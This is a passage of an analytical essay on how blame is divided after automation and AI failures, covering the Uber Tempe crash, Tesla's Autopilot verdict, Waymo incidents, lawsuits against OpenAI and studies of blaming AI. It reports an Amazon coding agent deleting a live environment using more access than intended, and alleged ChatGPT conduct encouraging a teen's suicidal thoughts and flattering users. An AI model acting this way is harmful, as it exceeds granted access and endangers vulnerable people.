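In both accidents the operators had poor information, and earlier decisions by managers and designers limited what they could do. The operators also made mistakes that turned a manageable fault into a disaster, and recovering from a stall is a basic flying skill. Elish accepts this, but she objects that "human error" in such cases nearly always means the operator's error and seldom the designer's. She chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often operators take more than their share of the blame.

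Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician typed certain commands too quickly, the machine delivered radiation while the screen indicated that it had not. The *New York Times* blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are most likely to be blamed just after a sudden, well-publicised accident. The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, was such an accident, and a camera had also filmed the operator.

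### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and its only occupant was the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the impact from the car's data. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software changed its label for her several times, switching among vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane, although she was steadily crossing the road. It never labelled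 her a pedestrian, and Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

The system did not register an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to hold off braking for one second in an emergency, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently, and it did not alert the driver during that second. After that, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, which was no longer possible. An alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

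Volvo had built its own emergency braking into the car. Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

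Video from inside the car showed that Vasquez spent 34% of the driving time looking toward the bottom of the centre console, and that she glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. Her account was streaming a television show during the whole trip, and the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. Her lawyers disputed this, according to Newsday (2023), saying that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but its log showed no activity at the time.

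Uber had made the operator's job harder. Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log what the software did. Uber then fitted a simpler tablet and gave both tasks to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Supervisors rarely watched recordings from the cameras inside the cars, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. Even so, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no manager who worked only on safety.

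Arizona did not require a company testing with a person in the car to apply for permission or describe how it would manage the risks.

### What each party paid

The next day, Uber stopped all testing on public roads. On 26 March Arizona's governor ordered the state to suspend Uber's tests there. The order applied only to Uber and the rules stayed the same, so 20 months later other companies could still test in Arizona as Uber had. Pennsylvania went further and published guidance on testing that July. Officials there told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona programme. Vasquez lost her job. In December 2018 Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car.

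The criminal case took much longer. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the file to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" in a short letter that gave no reasons. With Uber out of the case, the conflict disappeared, and Polk sent the file back for Maricopa to consider charges. She also recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, because the collision video probably did not show events accurately. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found it much better lit than it looked in the video, which weakened Vasquez's claim that Herzberg "came out of nowhere".

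Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. The charge carried at least a year in prison, KTNV reported. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, after which the felony could become a misdemeanor. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that once Uber put her in the car without a second employee, it was "not a question of if but when".

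In November 2019, the NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The board does not assign blame, but readers will see a ranking with the driver at the top.

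| Party | What it could have done | What it knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Put the phone away and watched the road | The ban on phones, and that people crossed outside crosswalks | Job loss, a guilty plea and three years' probation |
| Uber | Kept a second person in the car, left Volvo's braking on, reviewed the videos | That drivers were using phones, and that its software did not expect people to cross outside crosswalks | A settlement, a nine-month halt to testing and suspension in Arizona, but no criminal charge |
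| Arizona | Required a safety plan before allowing tests | That companies were testing unfinished systems on its roads | Criticism and recommendations from the NTSB |

Uber had far more ways to prevent the death than the operator, and more time to use them. Its repairs after the crash are good evidence of this. It changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's braking could stay on, removed the one-second delay, kept an object's history when its label changed, and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and missed Herzberg.

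Hindsight makes this comparison too harsh, but Uber's managers knew about part of the danger in advance. The company trained its drivers to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, while its software could not account for them. Punishment was therefore out of proportion to control, at least in the criminal case, where Vasquez received all of the punishment though she was only partly at fault.

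### Was the driver a scapegoat?

Vasquez bore some of the blame. According to the NTSB, she took a phone from her backpack and put it in the console about 15 minutes before the drive began, and streamed a show for the whole trip. She chose to do this, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their jobs with misleading instruments. The board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

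There are good reasons to hold such operators to account. Uber's whole design for emergencies relied on the driver, who had at least three weeks of training and was paid to watch the road. If drivers who ignore that duty face no consequences, others have less reason to take it seriously. Elish herself calls it reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice. And if prosecutors had not pursued Vasquez, Herzberg's death would have led to no criminal conviction, since they had already decided not to charge the company.

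Scapegoating also requires that someone moved the blame or knowingly left it in the wrong place. MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) describes headlines that focused on Uber at first and on the driver within days. By then, the public had seen video of her looking down, and Tempe's police chief had told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault. But a video like that would draw attention to the driver without any help from Uber. If Uber kept silent about its own failings, that could count as knowingly leaving the blame in the wrong place, but the NTSB did not examine this.

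The Tempe case also departs from Elish's theory in an important way, because the technology in a moral crumple zone comes out looking faultless and Uber's software did not. The NTSB published the software's errors second by second, and Newsday describes how the death forced other companies to slow their plans for automated taxis. The theory fits the criminal case much better than the wider public response. It fits the criminal case even better if the lawyers were right about the work phone, because Uber's own messages would then have been part of the distraction. No jury tested that claim, because the guilty plea ended the case.

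Marc Green, a specialist in human perception, thinks that even the NTSB treated Vasquez unfairly. He argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the board correctly described how drivers lose vigilance after driving the same uneventful route dozens of times, then inexplicably named the driver as the probable cause. Aviation has seen this objection since at least 1974, when Jerome Lederer, a leading figure in accident investigation, complained that "pilot error" does not explain why an accident happened. He proposed separate categories, such as errors induced by the aircraft's design.

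### Supervising a machine that rarely fails

Automation complacency is the decline in performance when people do not monitor an automated system closely enough, typically because it seldom goes wrong. The NTSB cites research that found it in simulated industrial control, air traffic control and aviation accidents. Its own investigators had also found it in the grounding of a passenger ship in 1995. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so a safety driver's job becomes harder as the software improves. The board had already linked crashes of Tesla cars to drivers relying too much on the automation.

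Elish adds evidence from aviation that as automation increases, pilots' awareness generally falls and their manual skills decay. Faced with the same problem, Google's engineers decided that they could not reasonably solve the handover between car and driver, and changed the focus of their programme.

This research explains why a driver's gaze wanders better than it explains why Vasquez had a television show playing. She set up her phone before the drive, so boredom on the road cannot have been the reason, but the 73 times she had already completed the route in autonomous mode might have been. In a separate statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg attributed her behavior to those uneventful trips. He also found complacency among Uber's managers, who had removed the second employee partly because everything was going so well. The managers' complacency lasted months and affected every car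 in the fleet, but only the driver's appeared on video.

The NTSB's estimate that Vasquez had two to four seconds to react is for an attentive driver, but people supervising an automated car are not in the same state as people driving one. Green's wider analysis on Visual Expert criticises the Tempe police for ignoring this documented difference. If he is right, even a supervisor with no phone would have had less time than the NTSB estimated, although nobody can say how much less. It would still have been more than the one second Vasquez had after she looked up.

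Punishment affects choices, so it might persuade a driver to leave the phone at home. It does much less for a driver who is watching the road but no longer taking in what is there. Uber's policy made phone use while driving grounds for dismissal, and the company had already dismissed nine drivers for using phones, but according to the NTSB, Vasquez used hers anyway. The second employee and the camera with a chime address both phone use and inattention, and only the company could provide them.

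### "User error" at Amazon

Office workers now supervise AI agents in much the same way, approving some actions and letting others through. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that AI coding tools had been involved in at least two recent outages at Amazon Web Services. One, in December 2025, lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deal with a problem. The agent deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

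People familiar with the incident said in Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026) that Kiro normally needs two people's approval to deploy a change. In this case it had inherited the elevated permissions of the engineer using it, and a configuration error gave it more access than intended. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that Amazon made peer review of such changes mandatory only after the outages.

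Amazon called the cause "user error, not AI error" and, in a statement to Sherwood News, more specifically blamed "misconfigured access controls". It said the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence and argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. This argument has some merit, since an engineer with excessive permissions can delete a system by typing a command, and limiting permissions is the standard protection against both kinds of mistake.

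The word "user" does not fit that explanation well. Engineers in large companies do not usually set their own access rights or decide whether colleagues must review a change. Amazon decided both. It also had an internal target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding every week. One employee, quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The engineers who let the agent work without intervening share the fault, but by these accounts the company had more control than they did.

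The wording changed again in March, when further incidents drew attention to an internal meeting. Fortune (2026) reported that an Amazon document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had allowed a team's user error to have a broader impact than it should have. Amazon thus conceded that its systems were also at fault, but left AI out of its explanation.

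Elish's theory fits this case better than it fits Tempe in one respect, because Amazon's wording protects the technology. Amazon offers Kiro to outside customers, who would probably worry more about an agent that deletes working systems than about an engineer with too much access. But Amazon blamed an unnamed user in a press statement, which is much less serious for that person than a criminal conviction. The deleted reference may be further evidence that Amazon wanted to protect the technology, though documents change for many reasons before a meeting.

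### Evidence beyond the famous cases

The philosopher David Danks warned in 2026 that workers could become scapegoats when AI systems fail. Employers have a motive to blame workers, since a worker's mistake costs a company less than a defect in a product it sells or a tool it has told everyone to use. But this motive does not show that scapegoating is common, and the best-documented cases became famous because they were unusual in some way.

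The experiments on handoffs and shared control offer some support for the warning. Among recorded AI incidents, companies that responded often blamed a user or a third party, but their responses do not show whether anyone believed them or whether a worker suffered as a result.

In the bank-hacking experiment, by contrast, participants blamed the AI more than the user, who had made a harmless request. An engineer whose agent deletes a system when asked to fix a fault seems more like that user than like Vasquez, so the public may be less willing than Amazon to call the deletion user error. The engineer's manager, who decides on any reprimand, may see it differently.

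To settle the question, researchers would have to compare what happened to employees after a large number of AI failures, including minor ones, with what the employees and their employers each controlled. Headlines and vignettes aren't enough for that. Employers hold most of the information needed and have little reason to publish it.

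## When the company is blamed

Prosecutors convicted the distracted driver in Tempe and never charged Uber. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a similar accident. A man using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, had looked away from the road, and his car killed a woman. The jurors assigned him two-thirds of the fault but still ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

People shift blame to a company more readily when nobody sits at the controls, when the company knew of the danger beforehand, or when its marketing promised more than the system could do. The Path Model accounts for all three, since an empty driver's seat leaves nobody in the vehicle to blame, prior knowledge makes the harm foreseeable, and exaggerated claims give an operator some excuse for being less attentive. Whether victims can identify a firm that is able to pay also influences whom they sue, and therefore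 whose conduct a court examines, even though ability to pay has no bearing on fault.

### The crash in Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a parked SUV when the car hit it. She died and he was severely injured.

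McGee admitted that he was wrong to let his phone distract him (Fortune, 2025). He settled separately with Angulo and the Benavides Leon family, so Tesla faced the jury alone. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had allowed Autopilot to run on a road it was not designed for and that the car had failed to alert McGee to the couple ahead. Tesla replied that McGee was fully to blame, because the law and the owner's manual require the driver to stay in control even when Autopilot is on.

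The eight jurors deliberated for less than a day. They found Autopilot partly to blame for enabling McGee to take his eyes off the road and then failing to warn him that the road was ending, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*. They assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. This split matches the pattern in the vignette experiments, in which people blamed the human more when the driver and the automation both failed.

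Tesla's marketing probably helped persuade the jury to assign the company the remaining third of the blame. The law firm Hanson Bridgett noted that Tesla insisted throughout the case that Autopilot was no substitute for an attentive driver, but made bold claims in its own descriptions of the system. After the trial, Tesla complained that the judge should not have let the jurors hear statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, which suggests that its lawyers thought those statements had hurt its case.

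### From a third of the fault to $243 million

The jury valued the parents' loss at $59 million and Angulo's injuries at $70 million, or $129 million in all. Tesla owed only its 33% share of this compensation, about $19.5 million for the family and $23.1 million for Angulo, a total of $42.6 million. McGee's 67% share came to $86.4 million, but he was not a defendant and will not pay it, according to The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). The plaintiffs keep whatever he paid in the earlier settlement.

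The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. It charged the full sum to Tesla, with no reduction for McGee's share of the fault. Tesla therefore owed nearly twice what the jury thought the victims had lost, although its share of the fault was a third.

Most of the dispute over the money concerns the punitive damages. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that Florida law allowed none in this case. Failing that, it asked the judge to cap them at three times the compensation awarded against Tesla, or at an amount equal to that compensation. The table shows what Tesla would owe under each outcome if its share of the compensation stayed at $42.6 million.

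| Punitive damages | Amount | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| As the jury decided | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| None | $0 | $42.6 million |

The threefold limit depends on whether a court multiplies the full compensation or only Tesla's share. If McGee's share counts, the limit is three times $129 million, or $387 million, well above the jury's award. Tesla also asked the judge to cut the total compensation to no more than $69 million, which would reduce its 33% share to about $22.8 million.

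Tesla could have paid much less, but it refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, Fortune reported. Angulo and the sister of Benavides Leon later said they had also turned down "a lot of money" in a confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know how Tesla had behaved after the crash.

### The missing crash data

When a Tesla crashes, its computer packs the camera and sensor records into what the company calls a snapshot, which engineers can turn into a video of what the car detected. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* reports that McGee's car uploaded its snapshot to Tesla within moments and then marked its own copy for deletion. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where an employee gave him some data on a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted.

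The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla searched its index under the identifiers for the car's computer and the trip, found no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs got the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. A hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart, found the data within minutes. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot just after the crash.

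The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the file and trying to destroy it. They asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to rule in their favour without a trial on liability, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. Federal courts usually reserve such penalties for parties that disobey orders wilfully or in bad faith. Tesla called its failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" of intent and ordered Tesla only to repay the cost of retrieving the data. A manager on the Autopilot team had testified that someone at Tesla probably deleted the central copy, but that does not establish why they deleted it.

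Both sides thought the recovered data helped them. The car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, while planning a path straight through the SUV. At 62 mph, it would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs said the radar had picked up the SUV from more than 350 feet, nearly four seconds away at that speed, and that the car never warned McGee. Tesla's lawyer said the video proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

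Nobody can measure how much the dispute influenced the jurors. Tesla called it irrelevant and argued that evidence about it had prejudiced them. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". If so, part of the award may punish Tesla for its conduct after the crash as well as for the design of its car.

Electrek appears to have been mistaken when it later wrote that the trial judge had sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations in October 2025. The October order that CleanTechnica (2025) quotes applied the rules of Florida's state courts, so it came from a different lawsuit.

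### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and the case was still pending in July. That month the three states' attorneys general asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share. They argued that excessive awards deter useful innovation.

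Other supporters of Tesla question whether it deserved punishment at all. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) points to the driver's 67% share of the fault and denies that Tesla did anything reprehensible. NetChoice, a technology trade association, joined the US Chamber of Commerce and insurers in arguing that the jury judged a 2019 car by later industry standards. Their concern about hindsight is reasonable, since the jurors met six years after the crash. But it is weaker against the claim that Tesla let Autopilot run on roads it was not designed for, because Tesla knew in 2019 which roads those were.

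Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggested that Tesla should take the verdict as a warning that its "blame the driver" strategy may not work with juries. The strategy had worked in 2023, when a California jury cleared the company over a crash in which Micah Lee's Model 3 left a freeway and hit a tree. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that nothing showed he had switched Autopilot on, Fortune (2023) reported. In the Miami case, McGee said that he had been using Autopilot, but Tesla still persuaded the jurors to put most of the fault on him.

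Few later cases will show whether the Miami jury was unusual, because Tesla tends to settle. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported another settlement in September. According to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*, a federal appeals court in the western United States dismantled a class action by buyers who say Tesla misled them about its cars' abilities. A Florida state senator's bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026.

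### When the car has no driver

Waymo cannot use Tesla's defence, because its robotaxis have no driver. In January 2026 one of them hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street beside a school at that hour.

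There was no driver to question, so the agency examined the software's decisions directly. It focused on whether the danger was foreseeable, as in the vignette about the stopped bus. Waymo replied that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison addresses whether the car reacted well once the child appeared, but a careful human might have been driving more slowly to begin with. The estimate also comes from the company under investigation.

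Waymo was blamed for a much smaller harm in October 2025, when one of its robotaxis in San Francisco killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a corner shop. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it pulled away. Neighbours built a memorial, and a city supervisor proposed letting voters in each county decide whether to allow driverless cars. A human driver who ran over a cat would rarely make the news, and a proposal to change who may drive would be even less likely.

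Waymo does not always get the blame, however. In the Denver collision described earlier, police cited the human driver who had rear-ended the robotaxi. Even when a robotaxi has no driver to blame, a careless driver in another car can still be blamed. But this did not fully protect Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, when its car hit a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path.

### Chatbots and the user's own conduct

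Chatbot companies also point to the user. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI did not step in even though its systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that Adam had broken its terms of use, which bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and bar anyone from using it for self-harm. It added that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had suicidal thoughts before he began using it.

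The last of these points is the strongest, because it bears on causation, which is especially hard to prove after a suicide. The argument from the terms of use resembles Tesla's reliance on its owner's manual but is weaker, because McGee was an adult with a licence, while Adam was a child who, by OpenAI's account, should not have been using the product without permission. A rule against using a chatbot for self-harm also shows that the company foresaw such use. And if the parents are right about the flagged messages, OpenAI had warnings about this particular user, whereas Tesla could not see that McGee had dropped his phone.

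In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and British Columbia followed in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others.

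These suits rest on consumer protection law, which concerns what a company told the public about its product, so the states largely avoid having to prove what a chatbot did to one person. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states' central claim is that the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested ChatGPT adequately. As the headline indicates, the states also blame OpenAI for the conduct of its AI agents.

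The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would make OpenAI change ChatGPT. Some also ask the courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). These remain allegations, and politics may influence who brings them. All eight states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general. In 2023, 42 attorneys general joined the litigation against Meta. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the brief asking the Eleventh Circuit to throw out the Tesla verdict weeks after his state sued OpenAI.

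### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued. In January 2026 it began using software to estimate users' ages so it could apply stricter settings to likely minors. In August it released ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. The timing suggests the lawsuits sped up these changes, although OpenAI may have planned some of them already.

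OpenAI also loosened its criteria for contacting the police after a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The company had banned the shooter's account the previous June over violent conversations. Staff had considered alerting the police, but the company decided that the case did not meet its threshold of an imminent threat. After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under the new criteria. The shooting was a deliberate crime, so it falls outside the definition of an AI accident, but the public blamed OpenAI because it had been warned, as in the Raine case.

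There is little evidence that any of these changes has reduced harm. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a new model fell short of its standards 65% to 80% less often in conversations about mental health crises. This figure measures the model's replies by the company's own criteria, not whether fewer people came to harm. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for children, said in October 2026 that some of the protections in ChatGPT for Teens do not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it can offer teenagers a safe product. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous. The effect of police referrals is even harder to assess, because a lower threshold will include many people who would never have acted, and there is no way to count the attacks that referrals prevented.

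A comparison of self-harm rates among similar teenagers with and without the protections would provide better evidence. OpenAI has the usage data for such a study, and hospitals and public agencies have the health records.

A company that accepts new restrictions has reason to want its competitors to accept them too. In August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger child safety measures as part of an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' use of social media. According to Fortune, Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI responded to the eight states by calling for policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

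### Who answers for recorded incidents

The cases above went to court or drew the attention of governments, but most incidents do neither. To see what happens more generally, Richards and colleagues studied 962 incidents and 4,743 associated reports in the AI Incident Database. They first sorted all the incidents by who had built the system, who had run it and whom it had harmed. They then read the 638 reports on the 48 incidents to which the database's editors had attached at least one "response". Finally, they grouped similar incidents to see which kinds drew a reaction.

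The editors defined a response as a public, official acknowledgement from a company or person allegedly responsible. They tagged 163 reports as responses, but only five met the definition. The rest covered reactions from victims, parents or legislators, or companies' answers to journalists or regulators. The official responses concerned a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages, a security robot that ran into a toddler, and Google's Gemini, which generated images of racially diverse Nazis. The companies promised to improve, but didn't say what they had learned or would do differently.

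The study counts responses but does not record who was held responsible in each incident, so it cannot show how often companies take the blame. The closest evidence it has comes from incidents that harmed users and in which the company that built the system also ran it. Large technology companies alone accounted for 174 of these, but only seven, across companies of any size, had a tagged response. In three of the seven, authorities held the company to account, in some cases under existing trading or data laws. In the others, the response was mostly insubstantial, such as a statement or a temporarily disabled feature.

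So a company that is easy to identify is no more likely to answer in public, even if it is easier to sue. The identity of the victim may matter more. Microsoft wrote a blog post when its chatbot abused users, but opened an official inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation. Businesses that built products on another company's language model seem to shield the model's developer, since Richards and colleagues found no response from a large technology company in those cases.

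These patterns are tentative. The editors began tagging responses only in 2023, and a missing tag does not prove that a company stayed silent.

Richards and colleagues noticed that the Tesla crashes in the database involving emergency vehicles caused a different kind of controversy. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, journalists asked why the company was allowed to sell an unfinished product and said little about the driver. They also pointed out that it was the third such collision with an emergency vehicle. One crash can look like a driver's mistake, but several similar crashes with different drivers suggest that something the cars have in common is the cause.

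## When the technology is blamed

When Teslas kept hitting emergency vehicles, reporters turned their attention from the drivers to the company. People sometimes go further and blame "the algorithm", or AI in general. This can protect the managers who chose to use the system, because nobody can question, sue or fire software. It can also hurt companies that make similar technology but had nothing to do with the failure.

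### Human-like AI and the company's share

In 2020 Stanford Medical Center included only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians in a priority round of Covid vaccines, although many of them were treating patients with the disease. Some administrators and remote workers were included. Managers apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms". Residents chanted "Algorithm sucks", but some also held signs reading "We don't trust them".

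In the first of three studies in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, the psychologist Minjoo Joo (2024) had 180 participants each read three stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. They rated the AI's mental abilities, including planning and feeling emotions, on a seven-point scale, then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point on the scale, participants assigned the AI about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility and the company about 3 points less. The shares of the programmer and the government did not reliably change.

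The study does not show that seeing a mind in the AI caused the shift, since people who want to blame an AI may also be quicker to see a mind in it. Because the total was fixed, any points the AI gained also had to come from someone else. Joo therefore ran experiments that varied the description. Some participants read about an AI called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who had a dog and liked *Star Wars*, while others read about an unnamed program that did the same thing. The description of Tay raised the average rating of the AI's mind from 2.3 to 3.0. Across the three studies, participants who saw more of a mind in the AI blamed it more.

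Changing only the grammar has a weaker effect. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. One version presented the chatbot as acting by itself and the other as the company's tool. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the company's responsibility at 72.1 in the first version and 69.3 in the second, and the AI's at about 49 in both. A regression that included participants' experience with AI found that they held the company less responsible when the chatbot was presented as acting by itself, but the averages differ slightly in the opposite direction, so the evidence is thin. Participants assigned the most responsibility to the company in both versions.

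Inside companies, the staff who should have checked the work may escape blame. State of Brand's *New Data Proves Your 'AI Employee' Is Destroying Trust* (2026) describes an experiment by the consulting firm BCG, in which 1,261 managers reviewed documents containing deliberate errors. The researchers told them that the author was an AI tool, a human called Alex or an "AI employee" called ALEX-3. The label had an effect among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. When the author was described as an AI employee rather than a tool, these managers' sense of personal accountability fell by 9 percentage points, the accountability they assigned to the AI rose by 8, and they caught 18% fewer errors. One participant's company had an agent called Kevin, and when something went wrong the team would say that "Kevin made a mistake".

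Raji Srinivasan and Gulen Sarial-Abi found that consumers forgive algorithms more readily than people when a company's marketing goes wrong, according to the American Marketing Association (2021). But consumers were less forgiving when the company had made the algorithm seem human, according to the American Marketing Association's *Study suggests consumers are less forgiving of brand failures*. In *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, De Freitas (2025) also says companies should expect people to judge human-like AI more harshly.

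These findings do not necessarily contradict Joo's, because Joo asked people to divide up responsibility, while the marketing researchers asked how they felt about the brand. A company could be assigned less responsibility and still lose more goodwill, so a human-like design is an unreliable way to escape blame.

### UnitedHealth's defence

Killoran and Park use the UnitedHealth lawsuit as their main example of how responsibility spreads among developers, administrators and software until nobody clearly holds it. However, UnitedHealth has not blamed its algorithm, nH Predict. The families say the algorithm decided, while the company maintains that it was only a guide for human reviewers.

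Their remaining claims depend on this question. A federal judge dismissed several other claims because federal law overrode them, but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's policy documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. The company wanted to begin with evidence only on whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians for the named patients, but the court refused.

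In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota went further in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026). It ordered UnitedHealth to identify the people who designed and approved the tool, and to hand over records of its internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended coverage. The company objected that one request rested on the "faulty premise" that the tool made coverage decisions, but the court left that argument for later. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data.

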